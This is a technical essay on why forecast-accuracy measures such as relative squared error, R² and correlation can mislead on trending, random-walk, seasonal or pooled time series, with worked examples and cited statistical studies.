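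A longer window doesn't fix this. For independent, normally distributed data, the standard deviation of the sample variance is √(2/(n − 1)) times its expected value, or about 4% for 1,518 observations. For a random walk it is about 89%, whether the window is 1,518 days or a million, because a random walk has no fixed variance for the sample variance to converge to.

Stationary series in which neighbouring values are closely related fall in between. In the earlier equation, $y_{t+1} = \phi y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}$, with $\phi$ below 1, the long-run variance of $y$ is $\sigma^2/(1-\phi^2)$, so the best one-step forecast has an RSE of $\sqrt{1-\phi^2}$. That is 0.44 for $\phi = 0.9$ and 0.14 for $\phi = 0.99$. These scores are also low, but they are properties of the series and would be the same in any long window, whereas at $\phi = 1$ the score depends on the window.

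### The same forecast from a fixed origin

So far the distortion has flattered the forecast. If the researcher makes all the forecasts from one date, it goes the other way.

From a fixed origin, the naive forecast stays at the last training value, $y_0$, so the formula given earlier for a constant guess applies. Dividing through by the squared deviations of the outcomes gives

$$\text{RSE}^2 = 1 + \frac{(\bar{y}-y_0)^2}{s_y^2},$$

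where $s_y^2$ is the variance of the outcomes in the test window. No constant forecast can therefore score below 1. On a random walk, the expected squared distance between $y_0$ and the mean of the next $n$ values is about $n\sigma^2/3$. The expected variance is $n\sigma^2/6$, half as much. So the ratio of expectations is 1 + 2 = 3, and RSE is about √3, or 1.73, whatever the length of the window.

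For a random walk, the last observed value is the best forecast anyone could make at the origin. Its root relative squared error is still above 1 because the walk may drift up or down after the origin, and the mean of the test window already includes that drift.

Hewamalage and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a simulated random walk, with forecasts up to 60 steps ahead from one origin. The naive forecast had the lowest RMSE, at 3.04, compared with 3.18 for a random forest, 6.44 for ARIMA, a standard statistical model, and 35.22 for a neural network. They did not report RSE, but the naive forecast must have scored at least 1 on that window, and every other method must have scored higher. A reader who saw only the RSE values would conclude that all the methods had failed, although the naive forecast was optimal and the neural network's error was more than ten times as large.

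The same problem occurs with a rolling origin when the horizon is long relative to the window. By the formula √(6h/n), the naive forecast's root relative squared error exceeds 1 once the horizon $h$ is more than a sixth of the window length $n$. On a random walk, naive forecasts made seven days ahead score about 1.18 over a 30-day window and about 0.20 over three years.

### Seasons and level shifts

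A seasonal pattern also raises the variance of the outcomes, but only up to a limit. Suppose an ice-cream shop's daily sales follow a smooth wave over the year, from 20 litres above average in midsummer to 20 litres below in midwinter, with random noise of 5 litres. The squares of a sine and a cosine add up to 1 and have the same average over a full cycle, so each averages one half. A wave of height $A$ therefore has a variance of $A^2/2$, and a forecaster who knows the seasonal pattern and nothing else scores

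$$\text{RSE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{A^2/2+s^2}} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{200+25}} \approx 0.33.$$

The seasonal naive forecast only copies the value from the same day last year, so its error includes the noise from both years. Its RMSE is 7.07 litres, but its RSE is still 0.47, which is equivalent to an R² of 0.78.

Both scores stay the same when the test includes more complete years, but they change when it covers only part of a year. Over 30 days around the midsummer peak, the wave is almost flat, so the outcomes vary by little more than the noise and the forecaster who knows the pattern scores about 1. Over 30 days in spring, when sales climb fastest, the same forecaster scores 0.86, even though the forecast errors in litres are no larger in summer than in spring.

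With a level shift, what matters is where in the window the shift falls. If a share $p$ of the days come before a jump of size $d$, then $2p(1-p)$ of all pairs have one day on each side of it, counting each pair in both orders. Half the average squared difference gives

$$\text{variance of the outcomes} \approx p(1-p)d^2 + s^2.$$

Suppose a household's daily water use varies around a fixed level with a standard deviation of 20 litres. Over 100 days, the naive forecast has an RMSE of 28.3 litres and an RSE of 1.41. If a lodger moves in halfway through and raises daily use by 120 litres, the naive forecast misses the jump on the first day, and its RMSE rises to 30.7 litres. Its RSE nevertheless improves by almost two thirds, to 0.49, because the lodger raises the standard deviation of the outcomes from 20 litres to 63. If the lodger arrived on day 11 instead, the RSE would be 0.75.

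According to Hewamalage and colleagues, a scale calculated from many time steps may not suit any one of them if the level of the series changes along the way. The water company's errors are about 20 or 30 litres both before and after the lodger arrives, so a scale of 63 litres is too large for either period.

### Which mean should the benchmark use?

Some of these problems arise because the test mean is calculated from values that weren't known when the forecasts were made. Two alternatives avoid this. One is the training mean, which Witten and Frank's textbook uses. The table of formulas in the book's second edition had this wrong for years. After a reader reported the mistake in February 2020, it was corrected in the University of Waikato's *Errata (2nd Edition)*, which specifies the training mean for root relative squared error and the test mean for the correlation coefficient.

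The other is a mean that moves, which financial economists use. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, wanted to know whether variables such as dividend yields could have helped an investor forecast the American stock market. Their out-of-sample R² compares each forecast with the average of all returns up to the month before, so the benchmark at every date uses only what an investor then knew:

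$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t-\hat{r}_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t-\bar{r}_t)^2}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the return in month $t$, $\hat{r}_t$ its forecast and $\bar{r}_t$ the historical average up to month $t-1$. They calculated that average from data going back to 1871, although many of the predictor variables had much shorter histories. This favours the benchmark, but they kept it because a real investor would also have had the longer return history.

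Goyal and Welch had found that the historical average nearly always forecast returns better than regressions did. Campbell and Thompson improved the regressions by ruling out implausible results, such as a forecast that shares would return less than safe assets. For annual returns, several predictors then reached an R² of 2% or a little more. An R² of 2% is a root relative squared error of 0.99. They argue that gains of this size are still worth having for an investor. Such a small R² is informative because returns have no visible trend, so the historical average is a sensible guess. If they had forecast the level of the share index instead, almost any method that started from last month's level would have had an R² close to 1.

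On a series that does not stay near its mean, both alternatives make the rolling-origin scores even lower. Using the training mean adds the squared distance between the two means to the divisor before the square root is taken, and that distance is large on a trended series. When the training set is three times as long as the test window, the final divisor is seven times as large as with the test mean on a trended series with little noise, and three times as large on a random walk. The table gives approximate scores for this split. The depot has 360 training days and 120 test days, and the random walk has 4,554 and 1,518.

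| Divisor | Depot, trend line | Random walk, one step ahead | Random walk, fixed origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread around the test mean | 0.14 | 0.063 | 1.73 |
| Spread around the running historical mean | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.58 |
| Spread around the training mean | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.58 |
| Standard deviation of the training data | 0.048 | 0.036 | 1.00 |

When forecasts are made from a fixed origin, no new data arrive, so the running mean is the training mean. The first two columns agree in the second and third rows by coincidence. On a stationary series with independent values, all four divisors would be nearly equal, and a forecast of the true level would score about 1 with each.

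Using the training mean corrects the fixed-origin test. The naive forecast now scores 0.58, which correctly shows that the last value at the origin was a better guess than the average of the past. But the training mean also makes the rolling-origin scores more flattering, because it compares the forecasts with the average parcel count of a year ago, which no depot manager would use as a forecast.

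The best case for the training mean comes from Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample $R^2$*. They define the out-of-sample R² as a comparison between two predictions that somebody could actually have made, one from the model and one from the average of the observed data. A positive value then has a plain meaning, that the model predicts new cases better than that average does. They also work out the average's expected squared error on a new case. The new case varies around the true mean, which contributes the variance of the outcomes, $\text{Var}(Y)$. The average of $n$ observations also misses the true mean a little, which contributes $\text{Var}(Y)/n$. The sum is

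$$\frac{n+1}{n}\,\text{Var}(Y).$$

With 50 observations, using the sample mean instead of the true mean raises the expected squared error by only 2%. But the derivation assumes that the old data and the new case have the same expected value, which is reasonable for the plants in that study. At the depot, the test outcomes are on average 240 parcels above the training mean. The expected squared error of the training mean is therefore 58,825, whereas the formula, applied to the 360 training days, gives about 10,900.

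They tested the alternatives in simulations with 20 to 100 independent observations. Dividing each held-out group's squared error by the group's own variance gave R² values that varied widely and were far too low in the smaller samples, and some of the bias remained at 100. This is a reason not to use the test mean, but mostly for tiny test sets. With ten groups, each held-out group had between two and ten observations, and the mean of so few values lies close to them because it was calculated from them. The effect would be negligible in a window of 1,518 independent values, but the mean of a random walk follows the data at any length, which results in the score of 1.73.

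Chemists argued for years about the same choice of mean when calculating Q², the R² of a model on molecules it was not fitted to. International guidelines recommended the training mean. Schüürmann, Ebert and colleagues (2008), in *External Validation and Prediction Employing the Predictive Squared Correlation Coefficient*, objected that this always overstates a model's predictive ability when the training and test means differ, and proposed the test mean. Their point follows from the earlier identity, because the squared distance between the means can only increase the divisor. Alexander and colleagues agreed, writing that the test mean is simpler and consistent, and that it is more cautious because it gives the lowest R². They added that RMSE avoids the question.

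A third group preferred to calculate the whole divisor from the training data, so that a model's score would not depend on how widely spread the test molecules were. In one of the group's papers, Consonni, Ballabio and Todeschini (2010) compared the formulas on simulated data and noted that they can lead to conflicting decisions about whether the same model is adequate.

Both sides are right about their own cases. If a chemist picks test molecules that are unusually active, the distance between the training and test means comes from that selection, and a model should get no credit for it. In a time series, that distance may be exactly what the forecaster had to predict. A forecaster who predicted at the origin that the lodger would arrive deserves credit for the 120 litres, but gets none when the test mean is the baseline. With a rolling origin, however, the naive forecast picks up the new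 level a day later without predicting the change, and it gets nearly full credit when the training mean is the baseline. Choosing between the two means cannot separate these cases, because the past level that matters to a rolling forecaster is the latest one. Measures that divide by the naive forecast's error use that latest level as the baseline.

### Standardised data and mean squared error

Many recent papers on long-horizon forecasting report mean squared error on standardised data instead of RSE or R². This is also a relative error, related to both.

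To standardise a series, a researcher subtracts the mean of the training data, $m$, and divides by their standard deviation, $s_{tr}$. Outcomes and forecasts both go through this step, so in the error the mean cancels:

$$\frac{y_t-m}{s_{tr}} - \frac{\hat{y}_t-m}{s_{tr}} = \frac{y_t-\hat{y}_t}{s_{tr}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{MSE}_{\text{standardised}} = \frac{\text{MSE}}{s_{tr}^2}.$$

The standardised MSE is a squared RSE with the training variance as the divisor (the last row of the table above). It is also 1 minus the version of Q² that the third group of chemists proposed. A standardised MSE of 0.04 means that the RMSE was 20% of the standard deviation of the training data.

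Because the divisor now excludes the test window, extending the test does not lower the score, but extending the training history does. For the same forecasts of the same test days, the depot's trend line has a standardised MSE of 0.0023 with 360 days of training data and 0.0002 with 1,200 days.

The exchange rates test the random-walk arithmetic on real data. Hewamalage and colleagues scored the naive forecast with the setup used for Autoformer, a neural network for long-horizon forecasting. This setup standardises each currency on the first 70% of the days (about 5,311) and averages the squared errors over all days up to the horizon. The naive forecast had an MSE of 0.078 for forecasts up to 96 days ahead and 0.817 for those up to 720 days ahead.

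On a random walk, the expected squared error averaged over $H$ days from one origin is $(H+1)\sigma^2/2$. The training variance of $T$ days is about $T\sigma^2/6$ on average, but it is much smaller for walks that stayed in a narrow band, and dividing by it raises the average score. Allowing for that, the expected standardised MSE is about $5.4(H+1)/T$, or 0.10 for 96 days and 0.73 for 720. With only eight currencies, several of which tend to move together, the agreement is partly luck, but both scores are about the size that eight random walks would produce.

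A standardised MSE of 1 works as a pass mark only if the test data keep the mean and variance of the training data, since predicting the training mean then scores about 1. At the depot, with 360 training days and 120 test days, that prediction scores 5.4, and on a random walk split the same way it scores about 3. A method that scores 2 may therefore be much more accurate than predicting the training mean, but on the random walk its squared error would still be twice that of repeating the last value at the forecast origin.

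## What happens when many series are scored against one overall mean?

The LSTNet formula compares all the series with one overall mean, so RSE can fall close to zero when the series sit at different levels, even if none of them has a trend or drift.

Suppose one thermometer is in melting ice and another is in boiling water, and their readings vary randomly around 0 °C and 100 °C with a standard deviation of 1 degree. A forecaster always predicts 0 for the first and 100 for the second. Scored separately, each forecast has an RSE of 1, because it is that thermometer's own mean. Scored together, the same forecasts are compared with an overall mean of 50 degrees, which misses every reading by about 50. RSE falls to √(1/2501), or 0.02, and R² is 0.9996, only because the forecaster knows which thermometer is in the boiling water.

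The shared mean is easy to overlook. *SCINet* (2021), which introduced a later neural network for the same four datasets, prints the RSE formula with an index for time but none for the series, so a reader can't tell whether the eight currencies share one mean or each have their own.

### Splitting the divisor

With $T$ dates in the test window, the squared deviations from the overall mean split into two parts:

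$$\sum_{i,t}(y_{i,t}-\bar{y})^2 = \underbrace{\sum_{i,t}(y_{i,t}-\bar{y}_i)^2}_{W} + \underbrace{T\sum_i(\bar{y}_i-\bar{y})^2}_{B}.$$

$W$ is the variation within the series and $B$ is the variation between their levels. The cross term vanishes because each series' deviations from its own mean add up to zero. Now let $S_i$ be the part of $W$ that belongs to series $i$, and $\text{RSE}_i$ the score of that series on its own. Its squared errors add up to $S_i\,\text{RSE}_i^2$, so the pooled score is

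$$\text{RSE}^2 = \frac{W}{W+B}\,\sum_i \frac{S_i}{W}\,\text{RSE}_i^2.$$

The sum is a weighted average of the separate squared scores, with the most weight on the series that vary most. The fraction multiplying it is at most 1 and shrinks as the series' levels move apart. For the thermometers it is 1/2501. The pooled RSE therefore can't be higher than the highest RSE of any single series, but it can be lower than all of them.

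Joining two periods of one series can also produce a better score than either period has alone. *The divide and measure nonconformity* (Klotz, Gauch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a river model with a Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (1 − RSE²) of 0.77 in one period, 0.75 in another that contains a flood, and 0.80 over both together. The corresponding RSE values are 0.48, 0.50 and 0.45.

Pooling also affects the numerator, where errors count in their original units. Suppose a forecaster misses a factory's hourly electricity use by 100 kWh and a household's by 1 kWh. The squared errors are 10,000 and 1. If the household error becomes ten times larger, the pooled RSE rises by only 0.5%, and a 1% improvement at the factory would more than offset this. Wu's code for MTGNN divides each series by its largest value, which would put the factory and the household on a similar scale, but it reverses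 this scaling for the divisor.

### How much of the exchange-rate score comes from pooling?

For a single random walk as long as the exchange-rate test window, the formula √(6h/n) gives the naive forecast, which copies the last value, an RSE of about 0.11 at three days. The nine methods that Lai and colleagues compared scored between 0.0184 and 0.0351. They did not test the naive forecast, so their results don't show directly how it would have scored.

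This can be estimated from each currency's typical level and volatility. The data run from 1990 to 2016, so the last fifth covers roughly mid-2011 to the end of 2016. The levels and volatilities below are round figures for those years, not values calculated from the dataset. The rates are assumed to be in US dollars per unit of foreign currency. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Currency | Typical level ($) | Standard deviation of daily change | Share of the naive forecast's squared error |
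|---|---|---|---|
| British pound | 1.55 | 0.55% | 34% |
| Swiss franc | 1.05 | 0.65% | 22% |
| Australian dollar | 0.90 | 0.65% | 16% |
| New Zealand dollar | 0.78 | 0.70% | 14% |
| Canadian dollar | 0.90 | 0.50% | 10% |
| Singapore dollar | 0.77 | 0.35% | 3% |
| Chinese yuan | 0.16 | 0.12% | 0.02% |
| Japanese yen | 0.01 | 0.60% | 0.002% |

The eight currencies' levels have a standard deviation of 0.457 dollars. If each currency is a random walk, its typical spread around its own mean over 1,518 days is about 0.082 dollars. The divisor is therefore √(0.457² + 0.082²), or 0.464. The naive forecast's RMSE three days ahead is about 0.0089 dollars, so its estimated RSE is 0.0089/0.464 = 0.019. If the divisor were only the spread around each currency's own mean, 0.082, the RSE would be 0.11.

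By this estimate, pooling accounts for practically the whole gap, and about 97% of the squared divisor comes from differences between the currencies' average values, such as a pound being worth more than a yen. Forecasting each of the eight currencies as its own mean over the test window would give a pooled score of about 0.18, even though each forecast would score 1 if its currency were scored separately.

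The estimate depends mainly on the volatilities. If they are all 20% too high or too low, the naive score is between 0.015 and 0.023. That range is narrow enough to explain a sixfold gap, but too wide to determine whether the naive forecast would have beaten the best published score of 0.0184. At 24 days, the same figures give a naive score of 0.054, inside the published range of 0.0445 to 0.0675.

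The yen hardly affects the pooled RSE, which would rise by less than 0.1% even if a model's errors on the yen were ten times as large as the naive forecast's. This is only because one yen is a small amount of money. If the dataset gave the price of 100 yen instead, the estimated naive score would rise from 0.019 to 0.026. If it gave all the rates as foreign currency per dollar, the score would be about 0.011 and the yen would account for more than 99.9% of the squared error. Rescaling every series by the same factor leaves pooled RSE unchanged, but rescaling only one of them does not, and currencies have no natural common unit.

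*Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026) reports scores for a single exchange rate, without pooling. Its machine-learning forecasts of the rate's level had R² values of 0.844 to 0.915, equivalent to an RSE between 0.39 and 0.29. The test window and horizons differ from those of Lai and colleagues, so only the rough size of the scores is comparable. A forecast of no change had a higher R² than all of these models at every horizon.

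### Two islands with no weather forecasters

Meteorologists have run into this problem. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, recall that one of them had published results in which wind-speed forecasts five days ahead seemed far more skilful than experience suggested. They traced such results to pooling places with different climates.

Their main example is an ocean planet with two small islands where weather forecasting is impossible. Each island's daily maximum temperature is a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of $\alpha$ on the first island and $-\alpha$ on the second. The forecasts are random draws from the same distributions, unrelated to the actual weather. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days on each island and used 100 forecast draws a day to estimate the probability of a temperature above zero.

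They calculated several scores, including the Brier skill score. Like R², it is 1 minus a ratio, here the squared error of the probability forecasts divided by the squared error of always forecasting the event's average frequency. The score should have been zero, since a resident who knew the island's climate would have done just as well. But with both islands pooled, the average frequency is 50%, and the score rose steadily as the climates moved apart. Calculating it from their set-up gives about 0.46 for $\alpha = 1$ and 0.91 for $\alpha = 2$. Two other common scores rose in the same way.

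Hamill and Juras also found the weighting effect. Their slides on the same work give an example of two places where the forecast chance of heavy rain is 5% and no heavy rain falls. The usual chance is 5% at one place, so the forecast's skill there is 0. At the other it is 25%, and the skill is 0.96. The average skill is 0.48, but adding up the squared errors before dividing gives 0.923, because the place with the larger benchmark error gets 96% of the weight. The different levels don't cause this gap, since each place keeps its own climate as the benchmark.

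The effect was large in real forecasts too. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of rainfall forecasts for the United States on whether they correctly predicted more than 5 mm in a day. They used the equitable threat score, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and should be 0 for random ones. The score was 0.415 when they pooled the whole country, but about 0.28 when they divided the country into six groups of places with similar rainfall and averaged the groups' scores.

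Hamill and Juras argue against pooling because differences in climate get mistaken for skill and real differences between models become harder to see. They accept that you can calculate the score this way, and a defender could say that pooling only changes the benchmark and that the score is correct relative to the new one. That defence is even weaker for the exchange rates, where the benchmark is a guess of about 76 cents for every currency, the yen included. Pooled RSE still ranks models by their total squared error, which is useful if an error of one cent matters equally in every currency.

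Hamill and Juras recommend testing a measure on a forecast with no skill before using it to score other forecasts. For RSE, that forecast is each series' own mean, which should score 1. In the thermometer example it would score 0.02, so RSE would fail the test.

### Scoring each series separately

The obvious remedy is to calculate RSE for each series and then average the results. Hydrologists often do this with the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency. *Accurate Hydrologic Modeling Using Less Information* (2019), for example, reports the median and mean efficiency over all sites, along with the number of sites where the model did worse than predicting the mean. With this method, the average RSE for the two thermometers would correctly be 1. The RSE for the exchange rates would return to roughly 0.11, which still makes the forecasts look better than they are, because separate scoring removes the differences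 in level between series but not the effect of the random walk.

Scoring each series separately is also biased, because it gives more weight to series that vary little, just as a kilogram of error counted for more in the bakery's calm week than in its busy one. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026) calculated these weights for ten French rivers over 20 years in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*. The river with the smallest spread had 54% of the total weight, and each of the other nine had less than 10%.

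They then described all ten rivers with one shared curve of daily flow. The plain average of the rivers had a mean relative squared error of 1.09, worse than using each river's own mean. A curve weighted towards the steadiest river scored 0.64, although its total squared error was 43% higher than the plain average's. The choice of error measure matters less for a reasonably good forecasting model. When they fitted one model to all the rivers, minimising the relative error instead of the plain squared error lowered the relative error on later data by 7.9% and raised the plain squared error by only 0.09%. But each version was still better on the measure it was fitted to minimise, so the ranking depended on how the rivers were weighted.

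If a series is nearly constant, its divisor is close to zero and its score can dominate the average. Suppose seven series have an RSE of 0.1, and an eighth varies by only 0.01 units while its forecasts miss by 0.1. The eighth scores 10, which raises the average to 1.34. If a series does not vary at all, its RSE is undefined. This can easily happen with exchange rates, since China held the yuan almost fixed against the dollar from mid-2008 to mid-2010. Klotz and colleagues found similar swings in a dry river basin, where the model's efficiency was above 0.7 over the whole test period but below zero in four individual years, partly because the mean is very hard to beat in a year when the flow hardly changes.

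Several methods can limit the damage. The median of the eight scores is 0.1, but it would be the same if three of the series had failed completely. *RiverScan* (2026), which scores a river-flow model at 608 gauges, reports medians and an average that caps each gauge's contribution at 1. With this cap, a gauge where the model does slightly worse than the mean counts the same as one where it fails badly. Klotz and colleagues tried a fixed divisor for each river, taken from the training period. This made the yearly scores steadier, but a trend would distort this divisor too.

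Tyralis and Papacharalampous suggest adding a constant to the divisor when the spread is small. This keeps the score finite, but the constant is in squared units, such as squared dollars. Unless the researcher rescales it for each series, the score again depends on whether the dataset gives the price of one yen or 100 yen.

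## Why can a useless forecast have a correlation near one?

CORR avoids the pooling problem because it scores each series separately. But a forecast can have a correlation near 1 when its numbers are badly wrong, when it merely shares a trend with the outcomes, or when it repeats a recent value.

### Right shape, wrong numbers

Suppose the parcel depot has just opened and handles about $t$ parcels on day $t$, with random noise of 5 parcels. The manager forecasts $2t$, so on day 100 the depot prepares for 200 parcels and about 100 arrive. Over 120 days RSE is 2.0, but the correlation is still 0.99 because correlation ignores errors of level and scale.

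This is the easiest fault to find and repair. RSE exposes it, and the manager only has to halve the forecasts.

### A shared trend

Now suppose the manager uses the number of books that a nearby library lends each day as the parcel forecast. Loans rise by half a book a day, with random noise of 10 books, and have nothing to do with parcels. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of each series' variance that come from its trend, and both trends are straight lines going the same way, the correlation is about

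$$r \approx \sqrt{p_1 p_2}.$$

Because a trend's variance grows with the square of the window's length, both shares approach 1 in a long test.

| Length of test window | Trend's share, parcels | Trend's share, loans | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 32% | 3% | 0.10 |
| 120 days | 98% | 75% | 0.86 |
| 1,200 days | 99.98% | 99.7% | 0.998 |

If library loans were falling, the correlations would be the same size but negative. A forecaster who gets only the direction of a strong trend right will therefore score well. The trends don't need the same shape. A straight line has a correlation of 0.96 with a smooth exponential curve that grows to ten times its starting value.

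### A lagged copy

The naive forecast of a random walk, made from a rolling origin, is the series itself shifted by the horizon $h$. On a chart the two lines nearly coincide. The forecast swings about as widely as the outcomes and has little bias, so the earlier decomposition of RSE reduces to RSE² ≈ 2(1 − r). Since RSE² is about $6h/n$ on a random walk,

$$r \approx 1 - \frac{3h}{n}.$$

A forecast that copies the last value of a random walk never predicts a change. Yet over 1,518 test days, the length of the exchange-rate test, its correlation with the actual values is about 0.998 one day ahead, 0.99 three days ahead and 0.95 at 24 days. The linear model that Lai and colleagues tested on exchange rates averaged 0.9734 three days ahead, so a CORR of this size is no evidence that a model can predict where a currency will go.

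RSE doesn't help here, because the lagged copy scores 0.06 on it.

### A century of nonsense correlation

Statisticians have known for a hundred years that unrelated time series can be highly correlated. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.9512. If the two series were unrelated and the 46 pairs of values were independent, the correlation would have a standard deviation of 1/√46, or about 0.147. The observed correlation is more than six times that, so by the usual test the odds against getting it by chance are many millions to one.

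Yule imagined an enthusiast explaining both declines by the progress of science, and thought the explanation absurd. He blamed the test, which assumes that each year's value is independent of the last. To show what happens when this assumption fails, he took two identical waves, one a quarter-cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero. Over a short stretch, though, each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is close to 1 or −1, depending on where the stretch falls. If you choose short stretches at random, the correlations furthest from the true value of zero are the most common.

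He also thought that the correlation between marriages and deaths would disappear over a much longer period. That is true of waves, because they repeat, but not of random walks.

Economists met the problem in regressions, which fit one series as a weighted sum of others. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated pairs of independent random walks with 50 values each and tested for a relationship at the 5% level. A valid test would find a relationship in about 5 of 100 pairs, but theirs found one in 76 of 100 pairs. When they used the changes from one value to the next instead of the levels, the number fell to 8. When they regressed a walk on five unrelated walks, the test found a relationship 96 times in 100, and the average R² (corrected for the number of variables) was 0.59. They also cited a regression of British consumption on the money stock and other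 spending from 1947 to 1962. Its corrected R² was 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes.

More data makes the test worse. In 1986 the econometrician Peter Phillips proved that as the series get longer, the test statistics grow without limit and the correlation does not converge to a fixed value. The correlation fails to converge because a random walk looks the same at every scale. If you take a walk of 4,000 steps, keep every fourth value and halve the heights, you get a walk of 1,000 steps with the same statistical behaviour as any other walk of that length. Rescaling the walks does not change their correlation, so the spread of possible correlations can't depend on the length.

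The variance of the correlation between two independent random walks was unknown until 2017, when Ernst, Shepp and Wyner derived an exact formula for it in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!*. The variance is 0.2405, which gives a standard deviation of 0.49. In their simulation of independent walks with 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of the correlations lay between −0.83 and 0.83. For 10,000 independent pairs of values, the range would be about −0.02 to 0.02. About five independent pairs would give the same variance as the random walks, so by this measure the correlation between two random walks of any length provides about as much evidence of a relationship as a correlation calculated from five independent pairs.

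Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, simulated 5,000 pairs of walks at each of three lengths. The table gives the average squared correlation.

| Length | Levels of the walks | Their steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.238 | 0.010 |
| 500 | 0.243 | 0.002 |
| 2,000 | 0.242 | below 0.001 |

With 2,000 values, 40% of the correlations between levels were above 0.5 or below −0.5. The usual tests on rank correlations, which use only the order of the values, still found a relationship in about 94% of the independent pairs.

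Misleading correlations are less of a problem for series that return to a fixed mean. For two independent series that keep 90% of their last value at each step, an approximation by Kendall, quoted by Granger and Newbold, gives the measured correlation a variance of about 9.5 divided by the number of observations. Over 1,518 days, the correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.08, three times the usual figure, but this would keep shrinking as the series got longer. *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (Douissi, Ernst and Viens, 2025) proves that the measured correlation also converges to the true one for a continuous-time version of such series, even when the two series are related.

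### How much of this applies to forecasts?

All these results on random walks concern two unrelated series. Whether a forecast and its target are unrelated depends on the forecast origin.

A forecaster working from a fixed origin sets the whole path in advance, and on a random walk the later steps are independent of that path. If the forecast is a rising straight line from the last known value, its squared correlation with the walk averages about 0.43, compared with 0.24 for two independent random walks, whatever the length of the window. The typical correlation is therefore about 0.66 in size. A forecaster who knows nothing has an even chance of a positive correlation, and it is often high. Averaging over many unrelated series would bring the score back towards zero, but the eight currencies are related because they are all priced in dollars.

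A forecast made from a rolling origin contains the target's recent past. Its correlation with the target stays close to 1 instead of scattering around zero, so the range of ±0.83 is the wrong benchmark. A researcher who checked the correlation of a lagged copy against that range would correctly conclude that the forecast and target are related, but the forecast provides no information beyond the last value.

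The remedy of using changes instead of levels does apply to forecasts, with some care about which changes to use.

### Correlating predicted and actual changes

For each origin $t$, subtract the last known value from both the forecast and the outcome, then correlate the results:

$$r_\Delta = \text{corr}\left(\hat{y}_{t+h} - y_t,\; y_{t+h} - y_t\right).$$

The forecast errors stay the same, but the level the series had already reached no longer improves the forecast's score. The table applies this to the examples so far at a horizon of one day. The last row adds a little random noise to the naive forecast because that forecast always predicts a change of zero, and correlation with a constant is undefined.

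| Series and forecast | Correlation of levels | RSE | Correlation of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, 120 days: the trend line | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Depot, 120 days: twice the trend line | 0.99 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| Depot, 120 days: library loans | 0.86 | 1.05 | 0.17 |
| Random walk, 1,518 days: last value plus a little noise | 0.998 | 0.06 | about 0 |

Real forecasting skill barely raises the correlation of levels on a random walk. Suppose a forecaster could predict daily changes with a correlation of 0.1, which would be valuable to a currency trader. On the 1,518-day walk, this would raise the correlation of levels from 0.99802 to 0.99804.

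The test needs many origins. With a single fixed origin, you subtract the same number from every forecast and every outcome, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The test also can't rank the naive forecast against others, so that comparison still requires a measure of error.

The correlation of changes can also overstate a forecast's accuracy on a series that keeps returning to its mean. If the series is white noise and the forecasts are random draws from the same distribution, the correlation of changes is 0.5, even though the forecasts contain no information about the outcomes. After an unusually high value, both the predicted and the actual change tend to be negative, because both subtract that value. The same effect explains the 0.10 and 0.17 in the table. It disappears on a random walk, because the next step does not depend on the current level. The test is therefore most useful on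 random walks, where the correlation of levels is also most misleading.

### When the less accurate forecast contains more information

Despite the problems described so far, the best argument for using correlation is that squared error can also favour a useless forecast.

Take a target with mean 0 and variance 1, such as a standardised monthly change in an exchange rate. For a forecast with mean 0, standard deviation $a$ and correlation $r$, the earlier formula for the mean squared error becomes

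$$\text{MSE} = 1 + a^2 - 2ar.$$

Always forecasting zero gives an MSE of 1. If $a = 1$ and $r = 0.3$, the MSE is 1 + 1 − 0.6 = 1.4, so the informative forecast is less accurate than always forecasting zero. Multiplying every forecast by 0.3 lowers the MSE to 1 + 0.09 − 0.18 = 0.91, which is better than always forecasting zero, but the correlation stays at 0.3. In general, the informative forecast has a higher MSE than the zero forecast whenever $a$ is more than twice $r$.

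Pincheira and Hardy (2021), in *The Mean Squared Prediction Error Paradox*, gave this conflict its name. They also proved that it can't occur when both forecasts are efficient, meaning that their errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the forecasts themselves. The proof is short. If $f$ is an efficient forecast of $y$, the variance of $y$ is the variance of $f$ plus the MSE, and the squared correlation works out as

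$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{\text{Var}(y)} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{Var}(y)}.$$

If neither forecast has correctable errors, such as a constant bias or swings that are too wide, the one with the lower MSE always has the higher correlation. Pincheira and Hardy cite many studies that found such errors in real forecasts.

They also looked for the paradox in exchange rates, comparing a survey of professional forecasters with simple statistical models six months ahead. For the Australian dollar, the survey's RMSE was about 30% higher than that of the other forecasts, yet it was the only forecast with a positive correlation with the actual changes. That correlation was only 0.083, and their data cover about 65 separate half-years. With that many independent observations, the correlation between unrelated series has a standard deviation of 0.12, so the survey may have contained no information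 about the changes.

A user also has to estimate the correction's level and multiplier from past data. With $n$ independent observations, this adds roughly $2(1-r^2)/n$ to the MSE for a target with variance 1, while the correction can lower the MSE by at most $r^2$ compared with forecasting zero. With a correlation of 0.3, this maximum reduction exceeds the added error after about 20 observations. With a correlation of 0.083, it takes nearly 290 observations, or about 145 years of half-yearly data.

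In *Correlation Based Tests of Predictability*, Pincheira and Hardy (2022) give a formal test of whether two forecasts are equally correlated with the target. The test assumes stationary series, so it can't be used on exchange rate levels, and it can't handle a forecast of zero change. They recommend the test as a complement to squared error and do not claim that the forecast with the higher correlation is always better.

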